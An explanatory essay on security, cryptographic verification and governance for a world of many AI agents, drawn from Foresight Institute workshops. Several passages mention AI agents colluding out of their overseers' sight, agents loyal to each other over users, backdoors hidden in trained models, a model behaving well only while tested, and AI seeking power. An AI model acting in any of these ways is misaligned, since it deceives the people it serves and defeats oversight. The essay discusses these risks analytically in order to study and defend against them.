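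Finding flaws has turned out to be easier than fixing them. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that an Anthropic programme had found many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but almost none had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. If fixes continue to lag behind discoveries, the same tools could help attackers more than defenders, so the group was right to include patches in its plan.

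### Encrypted models

Foresight has also promoted the idea of encrypting the AI itself. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer, which only the key holder can read. An AI encrypted this way could run on an untrusted machine whose owner could not steal it. In principle, people could also keep its answers from affecting the world until they chose to decrypt them.

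The method has some practical uses. Apple's phones have used it since 2024 to identify landmarks in photos without showing Apple the pictures. But it makes calculation much slower, which is a serious problem for large models. Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data and models sealed off from the machine's owner, has been more practical. It is faster, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Foresight made both approaches a focus of the Berlin workshop. It also gave Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich a grant to define what attacks cryptographic protections for AI should withstand. He expected to break many existing schemes in the process.

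Encryption protects better against thieves than against the AI. Someone has to decrypt the answers to use them, and a persuasive or subtly harmful answer is just as dangerous after decryption. If the encryption keeps safety researchers from inspecting the model, it may increase the danger.

### Contracts between strangers

None of these tools gives two agents a reason to keep a promise. Dean Tribble of Agoric proposed smart contracts for this in 2024. A smart contract is an agreement written as code, and running the code enforces its terms. According to Foresight Institute's summary, his main point was that strangers can cooperate securely because the mechanism itself enforces the rules. If one agent wants to swap 100 digital tokens for a web address recorded on the same blockchain, the contract can collect both and then either exchange or return them, so neither agent has to trust the other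 or know who it is.

Suppose instead that an agent pays 100 tokens for a roof repair. The code cannot check the roof, so somebody has to report whether the work was done, and both sides must trust the report. How well a deposit deters cheating depends on how reliably cheating is reported. If a cheat gains *g* and loses a deposit *d* with probability *p*, cheating is profitable whenever *g* is greater than *pd*. With a gain of 100 tokens and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the deposit must be over 400 tokens, and if nobody can observe the cheating, no deposit is large enough.

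In 2023, Shady El Damaty of Holonym listed checking behaviour outside the blockchain among the challenges for such systems. He proposed attestations, which are signed statements that support a claim without revealing private details. The parties then have to trust the signer instead of each other, which can still be an improvement because one honest inspector can serve thousands of agents.

A smart contract can also enforce mistakes in its own code. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the withdrawal rules of The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, to take about a third of its money. The contract ran exactly as written. Formal verification could rule out some such flaws, but only if someone thinks to specify the right property.

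El Damaty also mentioned Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. A working group at the same workshop discussed the wider problem of online identity. It thought that tying accounts to legal or physical identities was insecure, and preferred passkeys, cryptographic keys that stay on a person's devices and replace passwords. It also suggested that systems should check whether a message is authorised instead of trying to tell humans from AIs. That seems a better test when people send agents to act for them. Passkeys, which the large technology companies were already developing before the workshop, have since spread widely. Google made them the default sign-in option for personal accounts in 2023, and Microsoft made new accounts passwordless by default in 2025. A passkey shows only that someone holds the key, so an agent acting for that person still needs something like a capability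 to show what it may do.

### When faithful agents get bad results

Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation gave a talk in 2023 on a problem that better security would not solve. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, later developed the theory. In a delegation game, each person hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then deal with each other. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act as its person wants. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents work badly together, even if each is faithful to its own person. Either failure can come from conflicting preferences or from a lack of ability, so the theory has four measures:

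- individual alignment, or how closely an agent's preferences match its person's;
- individual capability, or how much of the payoff within its reach an agent secures, given what the others do;
- collective alignment, or how similar the agents' preferences are;
- collective capability, or how far the agents can get beyond what selfish play would give them.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car, to 3 on the autobahn and 0 on the beach road. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, for a total of 6. The total would have been 8 if one had taken the beach road. The cars end up with the lower total even if their goals exactly match their passengers' goals.

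Sourbut and colleagues prove that such failures can be extreme. In some games, every agent is perfectly aligned with its person and perfectly competent, yet the only equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, is almost as bad as possible. They also tested random games with about ten outcomes, varying one of the four measures at a time and holding the others at 0.9. People did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games.

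In further tests, the researchers found alignment easier to estimate from data than capability. But they assumed that an observer can see the payoffs of both people and agents. Nobody can directly observe what a real AI system values, which is much of the alignment problem. So the theory is more useful for working out what can go wrong than for measuring it in deployed systems.

The price of anarchy puts a number on cooperation failures. It is the best achievable total welfare divided by total welfare in the worst equilibrium. (Sourbut and colleagues describe it as a difference instead of a ratio.) Take two agents with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair goes to agent A:

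| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A should therefore defect in either case, and so should B. The best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 2, so the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the two, is 3.

### Agents that read each other's code

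If each agent can read the other's code before it acts, the game becomes one of choosing which program to submit. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code.

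The program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate is more robust. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it FairBot. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Because nobody can exploit FairBot, an opponent can get at most 3 from it, by cooperating. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, with a total payoff of 6.

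Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against a constant defector. The price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, so it is still 3. Readable code makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. There is still some reason for optimism, because a player who expects to meet either a FairBot or a constant defector loses nothing by choosing FairBot over constant defection. Both choices get 1 against a defector, but against a FairBot, another FairBot gets 3 and a defector gets 1.

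A more worrying result concerns agents that cooperate unconditionally. FairBot cooperates with them, but Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes the 4 from anyone who would cooperate regardless. They defend this by comparing such agents to a cold virus, which may technically "cooperate" with its host but which nobody feels obliged to repay. That reasoning is sound for viruses, but a person who has to trust an AI without being able to predict it is in much the same position as the virus, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's fear of a coalition that excludes people.

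Barasz and colleagues also warn that their set-up is artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long calculations. However, programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length can cooperate too, if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same equilibrium, so the idea is still in use. A bigger obstacle is that today's AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can fully interpret the numbers that make them up, even though anyone can copy them. Even reading a model would not be enough to trust it. Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford told the 2023 workshop about work showing that whoever trains a model can hide a back door in it, which lets them get the output they want by making secret changes to an input.

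### Preventing collusion

Collusion can use the same abilities as the cooperation people want. For example, two sellers whose agents agree to keep prices high have solved a prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. The price of anarchy does not measure harm to people who are not players in the game.

AI agents may collude in ways their overseers do not notice. A 2023 working group proposed to survey and classify the ways they might do this, and to use simulations to find which features of a market or game make collusion more likely. It suggested examining private communication and long-lasting identities. To counter collusion, it considered giving agents different goals, replacing some of them regularly, and adding agents that supervise the others and encourage competition.

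The group had good reason to worry that its measures would also hinder cooperation that people want, and that tools to detect collusion could be used for surveillance. An agent that expects to be replaced tomorrow has little reason to build a good reputation, and the identity group at the same workshop wanted identities that last. Anyone who can read every message between agents can also learn a great deal about the people behind them. The supervising agents could also join the collusion, unless their interests are kept separate from those of the agents they watch.

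Since then researchers have done more to organise the subject than to solve it. In 2025 Hammond led a large survey that divided the risks from groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and treated security as one of the factors behind them. At the 2026 Berlin workshop, Ben Hagag of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave a talk that Foresight Institute lists as "A Framework for Multi-Agent Security Evaluations". Such evaluations are hard partly because there are so many possible groups to test. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and a group may fail even if each of its members passes alone.

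Foresight has also paid for research on how cooperation arises. David Bloomin's Metta, an open-source project, places learning agents in simple grid worlds to study how kinship and the choice of mates affect cooperation. Helping a relative can benefit an animal's genes if the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. If something similar holds for AI agents, copies of one model would count as very close relatives, and people would not count at all. Agents that learned to cooperate through kinship might then be more loyal to each other than to their users.

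## Who would set and enforce the rules in a world of many AI systems?

Thiergart warned in 2024 that each power in a multipolar world may write its own rules for AI. Somebody would then have to reconcile and enforce those rules, and workshop participants disagreed about who should do it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted nations to govern AI through the chips it runs on, and one working group wanted an international laboratory for the riskiest systems. Others wanted to give the public more say, or to punish harmful uses without restricting the technology itself.

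### Control through chips

Aguirre's argument starts from the fact that very few companies can make advanced AI chips, while anyone can copy software. According to Foresight Institute, he proposed in his 2024 talk that nations first agree on rules, which cryptographic features in hardware and software would then make enforceable. He compared this to the way an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone.

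A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign statements about itself. A server in a known place can check the chip's location by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the key is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A stricter design could make the chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new signed licence.

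The iPhone comparison is incomplete because a phone's owner decides when to lock it, whereas someone other than the owner would have to control the AI chips. Whoever could sign the licences could shut down every data centre that depends on them. If a single government or chip maker controlled the licences, the scheme would create the kind of central power that Foresight's leaders want to avoid.

Several countries could share the power to sign licences. If there were seven countries and a licence needed five signatures, no four could issue one, but any three could shut everything down by refusing to sign. If the chips instead ran until five countries signed an order to stop, any three could protect a country that broke the rules. Cryptography can enforce either arrangement, but the countries would have to decide which one to use.

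Existing chips are not ready for this role. FAR AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), on a meeting of over 100 verification researchers, explains that using today's secure chips means trusting their maker and how it handles the keys, and that the chips offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Evidence from chips inside a hostile state's data centre would probably not be enough by itself, so researchers are also testing sensors that measure power use from outside. The sensors are less likely to leak commercial secrets because they give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing.

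The closest US legislation to Aguirre's proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would help detect the smuggling of AI chips to China. It covers where chips are but not what they compute. FAR AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee almost unanimously. The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia staff privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

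In November 2026 Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and periodic inspections could be enough. Rehman (2026) raises what seems to be a valid objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*: inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because smugglers could otherwise move the chips first.

Aguirre has since taken a position closer to Yudkowsky's than to Duettmann's. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls in its subtitle for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence". Control over chips could serve such a ban as easily as it could serve a world of many AGIs.

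### An international laboratory and inspectorate

The 2024 working group on international coordination included Thiergart, Max Reddel of the think tank ICFG and three others. It sorted AI systems into three tiers:

- High-risk systems would run only at an international computing centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with strict security.
- Medium-risk systems would be subject to international monitoring and classification.
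- Low-risk systems would remain under national law, with ordinary rules for computing power.

The group proposed a body to set risk benchmarks and standards, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A computing centre would be built in a politically neutral place, and control over computing power would help enforce the rules. To persuade countries to join, the group proposed offering them access to frontier models and a share of the benefits. It had not yet worked out how to fund and build the centre, divide its computing time, or govern military AI.

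This plan is far from the multipolar ideal. Many AI systems would exist, but one authority would control the most powerful ones in one place, which would bring most of the dangers on Duettmann's unipolar list. Unlike CERN's collider, a model could also be stolen, because its weights fit on a few hard drives. The best defence of the plan is that many governments would share control and could check one another, much as Miller wants institutions to do. Whether they would depends on the centre's voting rules, which the group did not settle.

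The military gap may be the most serious. If armies could build high-risk AI outside the centre, every major power would have a reason to call its best system military. The IAEA has a similar gap, since the five nuclear powers recognised by treaty accept inspections of their civilian sites only voluntarily.

No such laboratory or inspectorate existed in late 2026. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with China. Leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer a collective slowdown, but none of the companies wants to slow down alone. Even the European Union, which has an AI law, has struggled to write the details. Its formal standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, though a separate code of practice was ready one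 day before the obligations it covers took effect.

An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out that many rules for frontier AI depend on how much computing power went into training, but regulators have to rely on the developers' own figures. They estimate that a usable prototype of their cryptographic check would take about three years, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose chips.

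### Testing a model without seeing it

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three AI companies want to know how many serious incidents they have had in total, and their counts are 4, 9 and 2. The first company splits its 4 into three random-looking numbers, such as 120, −75 and −41. It keeps one and gives one to each of the other companies, which do the same with their own counts. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to 15. No company has seen another's count, although two of them could work out the third's by pooling what they know.

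The 2024 group "Better Incentives" wanted to use this method to test AI. A developer would contribute its model's weights, a tester would contribute secret questions, and both would learn only the score, so the developer could not train on the questions. The group also wanted to let buyers judge the value of private data before paying for it, and to check the quality of the tests. A public-private partnership would run the platform, funded by bonds and a tax on data. The group's members included Richard Mallah of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and Mimee Xu of New York University, who had argued in her talk that public data was running out and that tests were becoming too specialised to sustain.

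Addition is cheap in such a system, but a neural network also needs vast numbers of multiplications and more complicated functions, for which the parties must keep exchanging messages. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running language models privately. The largest model that anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), a record unbroken since 2024, while the largest public models have over a trillion. Das and colleagues also projected the time per token, or word fragment, for a larger model:

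| Method | Reported, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with a dealer who prepares keys | 23–38 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| Three parties | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| Two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours |

The fastest figures exclude the preparation, which for the 70-billion-parameter model would mean sending about 1.4 terabytes of keys per query. Even without the preparation, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about 32 hours at 115 seconds per token. If each answer needed 500 tokens, the test would take nearly two years, unless the testers ran many copies in parallel. Without the cryptography, such a model takes tens of milliseconds per token.

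Most of these systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol and at most tries to see private data. A developer with a financial interest in the score might cheat, for example by submitting the weights of a safer model than the one it sells. As *From Models to Services* (2026) notes, all such methods need the provider to run the protocol, so a regulator could not use them on a developer that refuses.

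Confidential computing may reach the group's goal sooner. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy software, presented a form of audit in which the developer keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps its questions secret, including any that contain classified data. This is almost exactly the goal of "Better Incentives".

### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could deal with the developer who swaps models. Foresight Institute (2022) listed a project called "ZK ML" (zero-knowledge machine learning) among those from the first workshop. In Berlin four years later, Pascal Berrang of Zeroth Research, a nonprofit start-up, gave a talk that Foresight lists as "Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Verifying Safety Properties". Berrang also teaches computer security at the University of Birmingham.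 The British research agency ARIA has funded his work in this area since 2025, and Foresight has funded it since January 2026.

Suppose a regulator has tested a model and wants to know whether the public is getting the same one. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that anyone can check in seconds, showing that weights matching the fingerprint produced that answer from that question.

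The checker can verify the result without repeating the calculation. Much of a neural network's work consists of huge sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the checker verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the developer replies with a simple polynomial that must fit its earlier claims. A false claim survives only if the random number is one of the few points where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. With quadratic polynomials and random numbers from a range of 2⁶⁴, a cheating developer would succeed less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

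Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that it takes just under 15 minutes to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

But the computation these proofs require is falling quickly. In August 2026 the company Attestable reported proofs for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model at 53 tokens per second on one chip, which is faster than most people read. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable's system handled up to 16,000 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of what the model accepts, and the company had not disclosed which proof system it uses. Rival governments would have to inspect the proof system before they could rely on it.

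Ben Bucknall of Oxford told the policy conference that providers may switch to a compressed version of a model at busy times or update it without notice, and that users have no reliable way to tell. Knowing which model ran is useful because a test result means little if the provider has since changed the model. However, the proof covers only the runs for which the developer supplies one. It can't rule out a second model in a data centre that nobody knows about, so Peigné and colleagues would also monitor the network between machines.

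A developer could also prove that its committed model passed a test, but not that the test measures safety. At the same conference, Anka Reuel of Stanford criticised OpenAI for using a health benchmark to support a claim that GPT-5 could help people make healthcare decisions, although nobody had shown that the benchmark's scores predict patient outcomes. She also showed that a reported accuracy of 90% for an AI that screens benefit claims could mean anything from 72% to 100%. A proof would make these scores harder to fake but would not solve either problem. The proof would also still be valid if a model recognised the test and behaved well only until it ended.

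Berrang's title suggests a more ambitious goal, proving the safety property itself. The best example so far is for local robustness, which means a model gives the same classification for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can prove this in five minutes for networks of up to 2.9 million parameters, without revealing the weights. That is a large advance on earlier systems, but a trillion-parameter model is over 300,000 times larger. Robustness is also easy to define, but nobody has a comparable formula for honesty or good intentions.

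Some safety judgements have to come from people. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study calculations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment. They prove, in a standard idealised model of cryptography, that no zero-knowledge method works for all such calculations. Such a method becomes possible if the source signs each answer. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the judge approved an output, but the judge could still be mistaken or corrupt.

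### Asking the public

Somebody has to choose the rules that cryptography can help enforce. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project told the 2024 workshop that decentralised power often protects people's control over their own lives, but that good decentralised decisions are hard to make. She expects advanced technology to concentrate power further unless people find better ways to decide together.

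In her best-known experiment, run with Anthropic in 2023, about a thousand Americans helped write a constitution for an AI. They used Polis, an online tool that groups people who vote alike, to propose short statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution. The new model did about as well as the standard one on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

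Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3. So the public had some influence, but the company decided how much. Siddarth concluded only that such methods work well for getting people to share information that isn't available elsewhere.

Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute argued in 2023 that voting alone isn't enough, partly because majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three equally large groups must choose whether to ban an AI product, license it or allow it freely. The first group's order of preference is ban, license, allow. The second's is license, allow, ban, and the third's is allow, ban, license. Two of the three groups then prefer banning the product to licensing it, two prefer licensing it to allowing it freely, and two prefer allowing it freely to banning it, so every option loses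 a majority vote to another.

Deliberation can reveal the reasons behind people's preferences, but it is hard to do with thousands of people. The institute's tool, Talk to the City, groups similar opinions and uses chatbots to help people explore them. Duettmann and colleagues report that a working group suggested using it and similar tools in school boards, healthcare and Wikipedia, but was cautious about using them in politics. The tool was used in politics first, when the engineer Takahiro Anno sorted public comments with it during his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo.

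In a 2024 talk, Josh Tan of MetaGov, a group that studies online governance, proposed publicly owned, funded and governed AI models, run by a national agency or a network of public services. He argued that these would be fairer and safer than private or open-source AI. Swiss public institutions released such a model, Apertus, in 2025, so the idea is practical on a small scale. The safety claim is more doubtful. Public models would increase the number of independent AI developers, but a government that controls the leading model could use it against its citizens.

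### The Seoul workshop on democracy

Foresight returned to these questions in Seoul on 5 July 2026, at a one-day workshop with the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Future of Life Institute sponsored the workshop, and about fifty people attended. Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation* lists it under a different programme from the security workshops.

One example is Team Mirai, a party Anno founded in Japan in 2025. Citizens describe a problem to its chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party accepts the draft only if the citizen confirms it, and proposals with enough support may become bills. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), the party won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with a little under 7% of the vote. Many of its bills make modest changes that few people would oppose,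 such as offering men the HPV vaccine. The party takes no position on divisive issues and puts them to a direct vote.

In a second project, Euiyoung Kim of Seoul National University ran an assembly of fifty randomly chosen residents to discuss climate policy. Other citizens could send in opinions, and AI helped clarify these and then summarised them for the assembly. In a third, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys in Singapore built Habermolt, which gives each user an AI agent that argues for their views in online debates. Users can read what their agent said and correct it. Of the three projects, Habermolt most resembles a multipolar world of loyal AI assistants, and it carries the same risk that people stop checking what their agents do.

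At the end, 57 participants, who build and study AI tools for cooperation, voted on 33 statements using Polis. The statement with the most agreement was that most current tools of this kind will fail once they face real political incentives. Team Mirai's record doesn't refute this prediction, because the party mostly avoids the issues where those incentives are strongest. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto was more pessimistic. He thinks competition will push companies and governments to remove people from decisions as AI gets better at making them, and he put the chance that things go well at about one in five.

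### Rules for uses instead of models

In a 2024 working group on misuse, Brian Behlendorf of Mozilla, Fazl Barez of Oxford and Janna Lu of the Mercatus Center preferred extending existing regulation to limiting what AI models can do. They were worried about people using AI to create viruses or nuclear weapons. They wanted legislatures to ban specific misuses and developers to share open-source safeguards. They also wanted to simulate misuse so that regulators could prepare, and to have a team ready to fix weaknesses as people found them.

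Marta Belcher of the Filecoin Foundation took a similar view in her talk that year. She thought the law should regulate what people do with AI and protect machines' ability to learn from the web. She acknowledged that holding individuals accountable for misuse is difficult and that international rules need to be consistent.

This approach has advantages. Fraud is already a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, medical regulators know more about medicine than a new AI agency would, and nobody needs the power to shut down the world's data centres. But the approach works best when the authorities can catch the offender and society can survive the first offence.

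At the policy conference, Stephen Casper of MIT described what happened after OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 with strong safeguards in April 2022. Four months later, another company released Stable Diffusion openly and without filters, and within two days it was the main tool for making sexual images of people without their consent. The Internet Watch Foundation found that photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse increased more than 260-fold between 2024 and 2025. Such material is illegal in most countries, but neither the ban nor one developer's safeguards were enough to prevent it.

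Existing institutions can also guard against engineered viruses by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, whichever AI helped design the virus. It is harder to see what these institutions would do about an AI that seeks power for itself, since there may be no human offender to punish.
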